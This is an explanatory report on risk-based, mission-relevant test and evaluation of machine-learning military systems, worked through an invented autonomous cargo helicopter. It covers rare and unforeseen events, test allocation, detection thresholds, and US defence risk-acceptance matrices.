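# Testing AI systems against rare and unexpected events in mission-relevant, risk-based evaluation

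## What risk-based, mission-relevant testing is and why rare events escape it

Test and evaluation means generating data about a system under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. For example, testers might fly an aircraft through forty landings and record each touchdown, and evaluators would then decide whether two hard touchdowns in forty are acceptable for a supply squadron. Armed forces, aircraft makers and carmakers have long used test and evaluation to decide whether a machine is ready for use. They now apply it to machine-learning systems, which derive their behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

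Risk-based, mission-relevant testing is a way of choosing which tests to run. A test is mission-relevant if its conditions and measures come from the job the system has to do, so that the result helps show whether the system can do that job safely. Testing is risk-based if most of the effort goes where failure would do the most harm to the mission or to bystanders. Both principles are hard to apply to rare events, because the worst failures are often so unlikely that a test programme of realistic size will not contain one.

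In an invented example, an army buys 20 uncrewed cargo helicopters to supply remote outposts. A machine-learning model uses camera and laser-scanner images to pick a landing site near the outpost, and the helicopter lands itself there. Each aircraft makes 500 landings a year, so the fleet makes 10,000.

### Mission, envelope, profile and risk

The *mission* is the job an organisation fields a system to do, together with the setting, users, other equipment and any adversaries. The helicopter has to land and deliver its cargo on time, without injury to the soldiers who unload it, and possibly while someone is jamming satellite navigation.

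The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as winds up to 30 knots and slopes up to 8 degrees, by day or night, in clear air or blowing dust. The *operational profile* is how often each condition occurs in real use, expressed as a probability distribution. For example, 70% of the helicopter's landings might be by day in clear air, 25% at night in clear air, and 5% in blowing dust or snow.

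How often a system fails depends on its operational profile. Suppose an aircraft lands heavily enough to damage its landing gear about 1 time in 200 in clear air and 1 time in 10 in dust or snow, for an overall rate of 1 in 100. If the same aircraft, unchanged, is sent to a desert where half of all landings happen in dust, the rate rises to about 5 in 100. A *failure probability*, the chance that one use drawn from the operational profile ends in a defined failure, therefore describes a system and a profile together, and it is close to meaningless when quoted without the profile.

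A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a power line across the approach path. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *risk* combines severity with the probability of the harm. A power line beside a pad that the helicopters never use is a hazard with almost no risk.

### Meeting the design and doing the job

Defence organisations traditionally divide testing in two. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its design. In operational testing, ordinary users try to do the real job with it under realistic conditions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that contractors and government testers share developmental testing in the United States, while the government alone conducts operational tests, before full-rate production or deployment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*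 (2023) describes these as two separate phases for the Air Force, in which an aircraft that failed its operational test went back to developmental testing.

A developmental test of the helicopter might measure how often the landing-site model detects a slope steeper than 8 degrees. An operational test would give the aircraft to a supply unit for two weeks and count the deliveries. The helicopter can do well on one test and badly on the other. The main American guidance on testing AI, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), gives a hypothetical example. A contractor builds a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons, and the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, the false alarm rate climbs, and troops may end up with a device that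 has an excellent detection rate but is unusable on an actual mission. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Realistic test conditions include more than typical ones. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs this kind of testing, includes critical and stressing conditions among those it calls "operationally relevant" and requires testers to cover relevant extremes of the environment. The simplest test plan, drawing landings at random from the operational profile, fits poorly with this requirement because it would give an unbiased estimate of average performance but very little data about dust storms.

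GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in May 2025 in the office that oversees operational testing, and that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. Whoever oversees testing, whether a system meets its design is still a different question from whether it can do its job.

### Spending a limited number of tests

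Suppose the helicopter's test team can make 300 test landings. If the landings were drawn at random from the profile, about 285 would take place in clear air and 15 in dust or snow. Under a risk-based plan, the team instead ranks the ways the system could fail by their risk and moves flights towards the top of the ranking, perhaps 100 in dust or snow and 200 in clear air. This teaches it far more about landing in dust or snow, and it can still estimate the overall rate of heavy landings by weighting each group's result by the profile. If it sees 10 heavy landings in the first group and 1 in the second, the overall rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 1%.

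The US Department of Defense builds the same idea into planning by requiring two assessments. A mission-based risk assessment examines what could go wrong for a unit that uses the system, and a "risk-based level of testing" assessment determines how much independent testing is necessary. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies both to AI-enabled systems.

The usual way to compare different kinds of failure is by expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. Two of the helicopter's failures have the same expected loss. The cost of the collision includes the aircraft, the cargo and an allowance for people on the ground.

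| | Heavy landing | Collision with a power line |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per landing | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss per landing | $200 | $200 |
| Expected number per year in the fleet | 100 | 0.1 |
| Expected number in 300 random test landings | 3 | 0.003 |
| Chance of at least one in 300 random test landings | 95% | 0.3% |

The last row gives 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, where *p* is the probability per landing, assuming that landings are independent. A team that flies the 300 landings will very probably see heavy landings and almost certainly see no collision. If it estimates the expected loss from what it saw, it will arrive at about $200 per landing, half the true figure of $400, even though it ran the test correctly.

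Shifting flights towards high-risk conditions helps only if the conditions are ranked correctly, and to rank them analysts must estimate the probability of the collision before the test begins. If they estimate 1 in 10 million when the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the collision gets a hundredth of its proper weight and the team will probably spend its flights elsewhere. Three hundred uneventful landings would not correct the estimate, because they would be expected at either probability. The allocation rule therefore relies most on expert judgement for rare events, where testing is least able to check it.

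Two risks with the same expected loss may not be equally serious. The army can budget for a hundred damaged landing gears a year. Most years have no collision, but when one happens, it may kill someone. For this reason, safety engineers usually grade severity and probability separately, in a table called a risk matrix, instead of multiplying them into one number.

### Three ways for an event to be missing from a test

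None of the 300 landings included a power-line collision, although everyone knows about power lines. Other events are missing because nobody thought to test for them, and more flights of the same sort would do little to reveal them. A *rare event* is one that people can describe in advance but that is unlikely in any single use. An *unexpected event* is one that nobody listed when designing the tests, whatever its probability. Unexpected events come in two forms, depending on whether testers knew about the individual factors that produce them.

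| Kind of event | Helicopter example | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but known | A power line crosses the approach path | Hazard analysis puts it on the list of tests; statistical methods estimate its probability |
| Known parts, unknown combination | Low sun, wet ground and a pale tarpaulin together look like flat, dry earth to the model | Automated search through simulated landings |
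| Never imagined | Outposts start marking sites with a new foam that scatters the scanner's laser light | Tests of how the system responds to surprise; monitoring once it is in use |

There are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume on machines that act without continuous human control, lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle. Eight settings for each would give 8¹⁰ combinations, slightly more than a billion, without counting terrain, bystanders or an enemy. The department estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios. A system can pass separate tests with low sun, wet ground and tarpaulins, and the team will still have no evidence of how it handles all three together.

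Events that nobody imagined need not be rare. If every outpost adopts the new foam, the helicopter will meet it on every flight. Such surprises often arise when a system is put to a new use. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. When a system has a human operator, the operator does much of the adapting. An autonomous system has to adapt on its own, under conditions that its testers may never have tried. The department gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was built for a low-intensity conflict, but is then needed in a war in which the enemy denies GPS.

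Events can move from one of these kinds to another as people gain experience. After the first accident with the foam, the foam is a known hazard and goes on the list. By definition, nobody can count the hazards that remain off the list, so a team cannot tell from any test result what share of all possible surprises it has covered.

### Why machine learning is unpredictable at the extremes

Conventional systems such as autopilots also face rare hazards and untested combinations. But testers of physical machines have had good reason to believe that a system will behave between two test points much as it did at them, and testers of machine learning mostly lack such a reason.

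The Department of Defense uses the performance envelope, the limits within which a system performs acceptably, to explain how machine learning differs from conventional systems. For an aircraft, engineers can state the envelope as ranges of altitude and speed and a set of permissible weather conditions. Inside those limits behaviour generally changes smoothly and slowly, and engineers know where the exceptions are. They can predict from physics that behaviour will change abruptly near the speed of sound, and from human factors research that two-way voice communication will deteriorate sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory can locate such abrupt changes in advance.

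In *design of experiments*, the standard statistical approach, test planners choose a modest set of conditions, measure the response at each and interpolate between them. If a helicopter lands well at 0, 10, 20 and 30 knots of wind, they infer that it lands well at 15. This assumes that the response is continuous and that the scatter at the tested points indicates how large the error between them can be. Machine-learning models can violate either assumption, and the Department of Defense concludes that these methods tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, published by the department's test office, adds that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only if somebody can describe the envelope well enough to interpolate within it and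 extrapolate beyond it.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare failures. The overall heavy-landing rate of 1 in 100 concealed a rate of 1 in 10 in dust, but a tester can identify dust and examine those landings separately. In many machine-learning models, the large errors follow no predictable statistical distribution. They can appear intermittently throughout the space of conditions, including in the middle of it, where conditions seem ordinary, so "edge case" is a misleading term for them.

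Small changes in input can also flip the output, a property that testers call *brittleness*. In the best-known demonstration, slight alterations to a stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign (National Academies, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, 2023). Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce. If the helicopter rejects a good site once, the team will want to repeat the landing to see why, but it cannot recreate every shadow and speck of dust in the original image. Even if the second attempt succeeds, it may not explain the first failure.

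Some inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without any data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. The committee judges that models cannot robustly detect that an input is unfamiliar. The landing-site model may therefore give a frozen lake a high score, while a pilot who has never seen one may at least hesitate. The National Academies consider it certain that any fielded model will encounter such inputs, even with better data collection.

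These are consensus judgements by people who test systems, and the guidebook's wording is "many" and "often", not "always". A particular model may well behave smoothly over most of its envelope, but a tester cannot assume so. The Department of Defense therefore recommends characterising average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods. Design of experiments may still work for the average. For the worst case, the department recommends red-teaming, in which testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next trial.

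After finding a failure, testers still have to work out how much it matters. *Robustness* means how well a system keeps working under changed, degraded or hostile conditions. Specialists often measure it on a model in isolation, by altering the inputs slightly and comparing the outputs. The Department of Defense judges a design's robustness by how well it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission context. Some of a model's worst errors will occur in conditions that real operations hardly ever reach, where the risk may be tolerable, while others will occur at moments critical to the mission. If the system misjudges a landing site on an empty plain, the helicopter has to make a second approach, but the same error beside a field hospital could kill patients.

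## From a mission to a set of robustness and safety tests

The consequences of an error depend on the mission, so a test team has to start from the mission, not the model alone, when it chooses tests. Planners describe the mission, split it into tasks, and identify the functions the AI performs in each task. They then list the ways each function can fail, work out how each failure would affect the mission and people, and rank the failures. For the highest-ranked failures, they choose test conditions, a measure, and a pass criterion.

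Teams that start with a measure rather than the mission tend to pick one that is easy to compute or write into a contract, such as the detection rate in the chemical-weapons example.

### From the mission to a list of failures

The cargo helicopter's mission is to bring water, ammunition and medical supplies to an outpost once a day, land close enough for soldiers to unload by hand, and leave. It has no pilot on board, and nobody steers it remotely while it lands. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing, allows testers to derive their scenarios from *mission threads*, the end-to-end steps by which a unit completes a mission. The helicopter's thread is to load, take off, fly to the outpost, choose a site, descend, land, wait while soldiers unload, and fly home. Programmes also record how often they expect each kind of use. *DoDM 5000.100*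 (2024), the department's manual on writing test strategies, calls the document containing these frequencies the "operational mode summary and mission profile", which is in effect an operational profile.

Most steps in the thread need only ordinary automation. The aircraft uses machine learning when it chooses a landing site and descends. The landing-site model detects people and obstacles such as wires, assesses whether the ground is level and firm, and ranks the candidate sites. It repeats its checks until touchdown. If a check fails, the aircraft *aborts*, meaning it breaks off the descent and tries another site. It has fuel for two approaches, and if both fail, it must fly home with its cargo.

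Most of these functions can fail in two directions, by overlooking something real or by reporting something that is not there.

| Function | Failure | Effect on the mission | Effect on people | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect people | Overlooks a person on the site | Army grounds the fleet | Death or serious injury | Highest |
| Detect people | Reports a person on an empty site | Late or failed delivery | Shortages at the outpost | Medium |
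| Detect obstacles | Overlooks a power line | Loss of aircraft and cargo | Possible deaths on the ground | High |
| Judge the ground | Accepts a steep or soft site | Damaged aircraft | Injuries if it tips over | High |
| Judge the ground | Rejects a good site | Late or failed delivery | Shortages at the outpost | Medium |
| Rank the sites | Prefers a distant site | Slow unloading | Soldiers exposed to enemy fire | Medium |

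The worst hazard is landing on a person, and it is to be expected in this job because soldiers who have been waiting for water will walk towards the aircraft that brings it. The problem in the last row would be easy to miss in a laboratory. If a model ranks a flat, firm, empty field above a cramped patch beside the outpost, an image test could not detect an error, but soldiers would have to carry crates across ground that an enemy may be watching.

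### Ranking the failures

The priorities in the table are rough judgements. Under US defence policy, planners must base their priorities on the mission-based risk assessment and the risk-based level of test assessment. The Department of Defense assigns both assessments to the programme's integrated test team in its manual on test strategies.

For the mission-based assessment, the team examines the unit in its setting, including climate, terrain, vegetation and enemy forces, and considers how threats might combine. The assessment must also cover threats specific to AI components. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as losses of control. The team may draw on statistical models, simulations, expert judgement and worked scenarios. It then produces a list of critical weaknesses, priorities for fixing them, and recommendations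 for design, testing and tactics, and revises the list as test results, user reports and intelligence arrive. For cyber attacks, the Department of Defense has a related procedure with more clearly defined inputs: the security requirements, current threat assessments, a description of the points an attacker could reach, an analysis of which functions are critical, and earlier test results.

Most of the manual's wording on this assessment is about enemies. The aims include identifying the conditions for a possible attack and evaluating how threats would affect the mission. But the helicopter's worst hazard is a soldier in the wrong place, with no enemy involved, and a planner who read the wording narrowly could rank jamming above it. DoD Manual 5000.101, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly closes this gap with a separate requirement for a strategy to evaluate the safety of critical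 AI functions. Its examples of harm are to users, equipment and other systems, so a team that cares about bystanders should add them to its strategy.

The level of test assessment also determines how much an independent government team can take from earlier tests. The Department of Defense lists nine example factors:

- the complexity of the system
- the degree of user engagement
- the quality of the requirements
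- the quality of the plans for fielding
- how closely the test environment reflects operations
- the adequacy of contractor and developmental testing
- the quality and extent of contractor support
- insight into the development process and the product's quality
- sensitivity to failure or compromise

Suppose the helicopter's contractor has already made 2,000 landings at a desert airfield with nobody on the ground. The government team can probably reuse those data to assess how the model judges dry ground, but it has to run its own tests with people or dummies on the ground. The Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing also requires testers to review data they have already accepted if a later hardware or software change may have affected them, and retraining the landing-site model would be such a change. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration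 changes among the reasons why testers struggle to generalise from particular tests (Department of Defense, 2025).

The department assigns no weights to the nine factors, so two competent teams could choose different amounts of testing for the same helicopter. The older *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010), from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, includes an example scale for office software. Testers rate each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for impact on the mission, and the two ratings determine the level of testing.

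| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Moderate impact | Severe or catastrophic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Level II | Level III | Level III |
| Possible | Level I | Level II | Level III |
| Negligible | Level I | Level I | Level II |

At Level I, evaluators rely mainly on data from other people's tests. Level II adds an independent test event with typical users in realistic surroundings. Level III is a full, dedicated operational test, and DOT&E itself approves the plan. Evaluators test each capability at the highest level that any of its risks requires. DOT&E offers the three-point ratings as an illustration and lets test agencies use their own. The Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)* still refers programmes under DOT&E's oversight to these guidelines for setting the level of test.

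DOT&E excluded weapons systems from the guidelines, and a footnote expresses doubt that a risk-based approach would help outside information and business systems, because risks to life are so common elsewhere. The helicopter example shows the difficulty, because the illustrative scale rates the likelihood that a problem will occur *during the operational test*. A power-line collision would almost certainly not occur in 300 test landings, so a tester could fairly rate its likelihood as negligible, even though the fleet should expect one collision in ten years. Negligible likelihood and catastrophic impact give Level II, the same level as a flickering status screen that is likely to annoy its users.

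A scale for systems like this one would have to measure likelihood over the life of the fleet. The 2010 guidelines contain a partial safeguard, since DOT&E tells testers to rate likelihood high when in doubt, and moving the collision from "negligible" to "possible" raises it to Level III. But the amount of testing for one of the gravest hazards then depends on whether an expert rates it "negligible" or "possible" before the first flight.

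### What the plan must contain when the system uses AI

DoD Manual 5000.101 governs the next steps, from priorities to test conditions and measures. The overall test strategy that the Department of Defense requires draws on the two assessments. It must also include simulation, and a plan for checking the simulation, so that testers can cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers can't safely have a soldier run under a descending helicopter, but they can simulate the event thousands of times with different running speeds, uniforms and light.

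The strategy must include standard model measures, such as precision and recall, and explain how testers will adapt them to the mission. For a person detector, *recall* is the share of the people actually present that it detects, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are real people. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish low recall, which leads to injuries, from low precision, which leads to undelivered water.

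Individual test plans must also account for realistic environments that could push a system outside its expected parameters. Testers are to do this by "identifying and prioritizing test cases within the specific performance envelope(s)". This focus on failures inside the envelope suits machine learning, which can make large errors in ordinary conditions. However, a team could follow the rule without ever flying the system in more wind than its specification allows. The manual relies partly on a separate test dataset, which developers never see, to cover unfamiliar inputs.

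The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, yet its rule about unexpected behaviour gives hallucinations as an example, which are mainly a problem of generative models. The manual covers the helicopter's landing-site model, which learned from labelled images. It would not cover the flight controller if the contractor trained it by trial and error in a simulator, or a language model added so that soldiers could talk to the aircraft.

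These rules may change soon. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, DOT&E promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals as part of a wider reform of weapons buying.

The Department of Defense's autonomous systems guidebook of September 2025 is advice on early and developmental testing, while the manual is binding policy on operational testing. The guidebook also differs in scope, covering military systems that act physically and independently, whether machine learning or complex programmed rules control them. In it, the Department recommends a similar approach, in which testers break down the mission and the system, test repeatedly, and build up evidence as the design changes.

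The department also notes that requirements for autonomous behaviour, at the top of the chain, are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. "Land safely near the outpost" is untestable until somebody states how near the landing must be and what distance from people counts as safe. A vague requirement can be enough for a crewed helicopter because the pilot decides these details. According to the guidebook, removing the pilot shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

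*Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025), a research proposal, offers more help with listing failures. It has planners look for risks under four headings, which might produce the following for the helicopter.

| Heading | Possible risk for the helicopter |
|---|---|
| Phase of the AI's life, from data collection to deployment | All the training images come from summer |
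| Problem domain | People lying down look like equipment |
| Learning algorithm | An image network changes its answer after a small change in the picture |
| Interaction with people, other equipment and the environment | Soldiers run towards the sound of the rotors |

Lanus and colleagues then arrange the testing in layers, each of which depends on the one below. Testers start with the conventional machine and its field of use, then test the parts that learn from data, and then how those parts work with the rest of the system and with people. The top layer is the test schedule. One test may be enough for a model that never changes, but one that developers update regularly needs regular tests, and one that learns during use needs almost continuous monitoring, with defined triggers for a new test. If the contractor retrains the landing-site model every month and the army tests it once a year,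 eleven of the twelve versions each year fly untested.

Unlike the manual, the framework can accommodate reinforcement learning and large language models. However, it is a proposal in a set of workshop slides, with no scale for ranking the risks it identifies and no results from a programme that has used it.

### The helicopter's tests

Once the team has ranked the failures, it can divide its 300 test landings, keeping to 200 in clear air and 100 in dust or snow. The tests with dummies include an alternative landing site, so the aircraft can correctly avoid a dummy and still land.

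| Test | Conditions | Measure | Pass criterion | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery | Clear air, day and night, nobody on the site | Deliveries completed within two approaches | At least 95% | 80 |
| Person on the best site | Heated dummies standing, lying, half hidden or moving; 60 flights in clear air, 40 in dust or snow | Closest distance to the dummy; deliveries completed at another site | Never under 10 metres; at least 90% delivered | 100 |
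| Dust and snow | Nobody on the site | Deliveries completed within two approaches | At least 90% | 60 |
| Power lines | Breakaway cords across the approach, some against a low sun | Distance at which the aircraft turns away | At least 100 metres every time | 25 |
| Jamming | Clear air, no satellite navigation | Distance from the landing site to the outpost | Under 50 metres on at least 13 flights | 15 |
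| Beyond the envelope | Clear air, winds of 35 to 40 knots, slopes of 10 to 12 degrees | Whether the aircraft turns back or lands without damage | Every time | 20 |

The pass criteria also come from the mission. Suppose an outpost stores three days of water and runs dry if three daily deliveries in a row fail. If 95% of deliveries succeed and failures are independent, the chance that any three consecutive deliveries all fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. At 80%, it would be 1 in 125. Dust needs its own criterion because storms last for days, and during a storm the outpost depends entirely on deliveries in dust, however good the yearly average is. If 90% of deliveries in dust succeed, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Failures may well not be independent, since a site that causes model errors one day can cause them again the next, so the team should also test repeated flights to the same difficult site.

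A third of the flights are for the test with dummies, though far fewer than a third of real landings will have a person on the site. A single breach of the 10-metre criterion is enough to send the aircraft back to its designers, but 100 flights without a breach do not show that the probability of landing on a person is as low as the army will need.

### When a safe aircraft delivers nothing

Robustness tests show whether the system still completes its task in bad conditions, and safety tests show whether harm stays within limits. Both come from the same list of failures, and often from the same function. For example, the routine delivery test penalises a detector for false alarms about people, while the dummy test penalises it for missing people. Both tests are needed because an aircraft that aborts every approach could pass the dummy test, and one that ignores people altogether could pass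 the delivery test.

US operational testers report on the two properties under different names. The Department of Defense defines *operational effectiveness* as the degree to which a unit with the system can carry out its missions. It places safety under *operational suitability*, along with reliability, training and maintenance. A system can therefore be effective but unsuitable, or suitable but ineffective.

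The conflict arises because the model gives each image a score for the presence of a person, and the aircraft aborts when the score passes a cut-off. Suppose the team records sensor data from 100 approaches with a dummy on the site and 100 without, then replays the recordings at three cut-offs.

| When the aircraft aborts | Dummy on the site, no abort | Empty site, needless abort | Delivery to an empty site fails after two approaches |
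|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 10 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| On moderate suspicion | 2 in 100 | 8 in 100 | 0.6% |
| At the slightest doubt | 0 in 100 | 45 in 100 | 20% |

The last column is the square of the rate of needless aborts, which assumes that the two approaches are independent. If a fence post that looks like a man causes both aborts, the bottom figure could be nearer 45% than 20%. No cut-off passes both tests. Only the most cautious one never misses a dummy, and it fails the delivery criterion of 95%. The other two meet the delivery criterion but fail on safety.

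The cautious setting is also less safe than it looks. It needlessly aborts 45% of first approaches to an empty site, so the aircraft makes about 1.45 approaches per delivery there. If the danger from power lines is the same on each approach, the danger per delivery rises by about 45%. An outpost that gets no water by air may also send a truck for it along a mined road. A test that counts only harm done by the aircraft would miss any casualties on that road, but the mission analysis can include them because it began with the outpost's need for water.

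Averaging the two results into one score would hide the problem, so the team should keep the criteria separate and report that the design cannot meet them. The designers might add a thermal camera, which would improve detection at every cut-off. The army might instead change the job by marking a landing pad and ordering soldiers to stay off it. Either change would require the team to return to earlier steps in the chain, because it brings new failures. For example, a soldier might trust the marking and stand just outside it while the aircraft drifts.

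### Uses outside the planned mission

Tests that planners derive from a mission miss situations that the planners didn't foresee. For example, a unit under fire might put a wounded soldier in the helicopter's cargo bay and send him to hospital. Nobody designed the aircraft for this, but units will try it. Six people with a stretcher might then crowd the landing site and hurry towards the aircraft before it has settled. The test programme included dummies that stood, lay and moved, but never in a group. A needless abort would also matter more, because it could cause a death rather than delay a water delivery. Crews found a new use for the GBU-12 bomb in much the same way. The Department of Defense warns that the performance of black-box AI components in untested scenarios is unknown.

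This is a good objection to tests that come only from the official mission statement, but a weaker one to starting from a mission at all. A team that ignored the mission could still test only a tiny fraction of the possible conditions, and it would probably choose them based on the data it already had. It would also have no way to tell which failures were serious.

Planners can widen the mission instead. Talking to a few supply sergeants would probably soon reveal medical evacuation as another use, and the team could then run the chain again for it. Planners can also test past the expected limits. In *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the Defense Acquisition University advises programmes to stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile and, for some systems, beyond normal operating limits. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense requires a monitoring plan to identify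 changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing.

These measures help with uses and conditions that somebody foresees or at least notices. The 20 flights beyond the envelope test more extreme winds and slopes, which were on the list from the beginning, so they would reveal nothing about stretcher parties or a new marking foam. The army can forbid medical evacuation until the team has tested it, but a commander with a bleeding soldier and an empty helicopter may well ignore the order.

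## What a risk acceptance threshold means for an AI system

Before the army can put the cargo helicopter into service, somebody must decide how much risk of it landing on a person is acceptable. That risk cannot be zero, because an aircraft that makes thousands of landings near people will always have some chance of hitting one. A *risk acceptance threshold* is the level of risk above which an organisation may not use a system, or may use it only if a more senior authority accepts the risk. In practice, people use "threshold" for at least five different things, so two officials can agree that a system meets "the threshold" while meaning different things.

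| What people call the threshold | Helicopter example |
|---|---|
| A line on a table of severity and probability | A death with a probability below one in a million is a "Medium" risk |
| The rank of the person who must sign | A programme manager may accept a Medium risk but not a Serious one |
| An absolute number | Fewer than one person struck per million landings |
| A comparison with a baseline | Fewer people struck than when human pilots land |
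| A capability that triggers safeguards | Once the aircraft can land in towns, it may do so only on fenced sites |

### The American military's risk matrix

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, combines a risk table with a signature accepting the risk. Analysts list a system's hazards and rate the severity of the accident each could cause. Any one qualifying consequence is enough for a given rating, so a crash that costs $20 million but hurts nobody gets the same rating as a death.

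| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

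The analysts then rate the probability of the accident and look up one of four risk levels. The numerical ranges below come from an optional appendix, and a programme may define its own but has to document them.

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
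| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level does not fall in proportion to the probability of an accident. "Remote" covers a factor of 1,000, so engineers could make a fatal accident 400 times less likely, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 500,000, and its risk level would still be Serious. Reducing the probability further, from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million, would lower the level to Medium. It can never reach Low, however unlikely the accident becomes. Only removing the hazard eliminates the risk, and the department does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as removal.

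The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. No cell of the risk matrix is therefore forbidden, but a High risk needs approval from a more senior official. Under the department's 2013 acquisition rules, only the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army, could accept High risks. Program executive officers, who each oversee a group of programmes, could accept Serious risks, and programme managers could accept the rest. The department moved the engineering part of those rules into *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a user representative of equal rank to the person accepting it must also formally agree.

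The signatures are due before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard, including during a test, but they don't cover hazards that nobody has listed. If someone discovers an unlisted hazard after fielding, or a known hazard turns out to be worse than analysts thought, the right authority has to accept the revised risk.

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, and the choice can change who signs. Suppose the helicopter strikes 0.9 people per million landings.

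| Exposure | Probability | Rating | Risk level | Who signs under the 2013 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One landing | 0.9 in a million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| One aircraft for a year (500 landings) | 1 in 2,200 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| The fleet for a year (10,000 landings) | 1 in 110 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |

The aircraft and the danger are the same in each row. In its rules for a large test complex in Tennessee, the Department of the Air Force (2026) warns that a hazard's probability has no meaning without an exposure period, which it allows analysts to express in hours, events, total service life or remaining service life. Analysts there must state the unit, but a programme manager who wants to keep the decision at his own level has an obvious reason to count by landing, so an honest risk assessment would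 show all three rows.

Who signs for a risk can also vary. At the same complex, the commander may accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside, but must notify higher headquarters within five working days. Group or division commanders sign for risks the standard calls Serious, and squadron commanders sign for anything lower.

The 2012 edition of the standard is still current, with a first set of changes made in the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The Air Force complex was still using this version in May 2026. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard distinguishes harm to civilians from harm to combatants, which is unusual outside defence. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it, replace parts of it or adopt a civilian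 standard instead.

### Rigour in place of probability

The Department of Defense largely avoids using probability to assess software risk because it concludes that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing fails because thousands of similar bearings have worn out, but most software is written for one application and has no such history. Software also fails differently, since a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the triggering input arrives and has no effect otherwise.

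It therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. Control and severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the *level of rigour*, meaning how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software.

| Control | What it means | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing else can detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
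| Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant | Another element must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | The software informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | The software neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

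At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it no longer has to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or safety testing.

The helicopter's landing-site model is autonomous and an error could kill, so its index is 1. If the army added an independent thermal sensor that could stop a descent, the model would become semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. Under the table, potentially lethal software can receive less analysis only when there are several independent safeguards.

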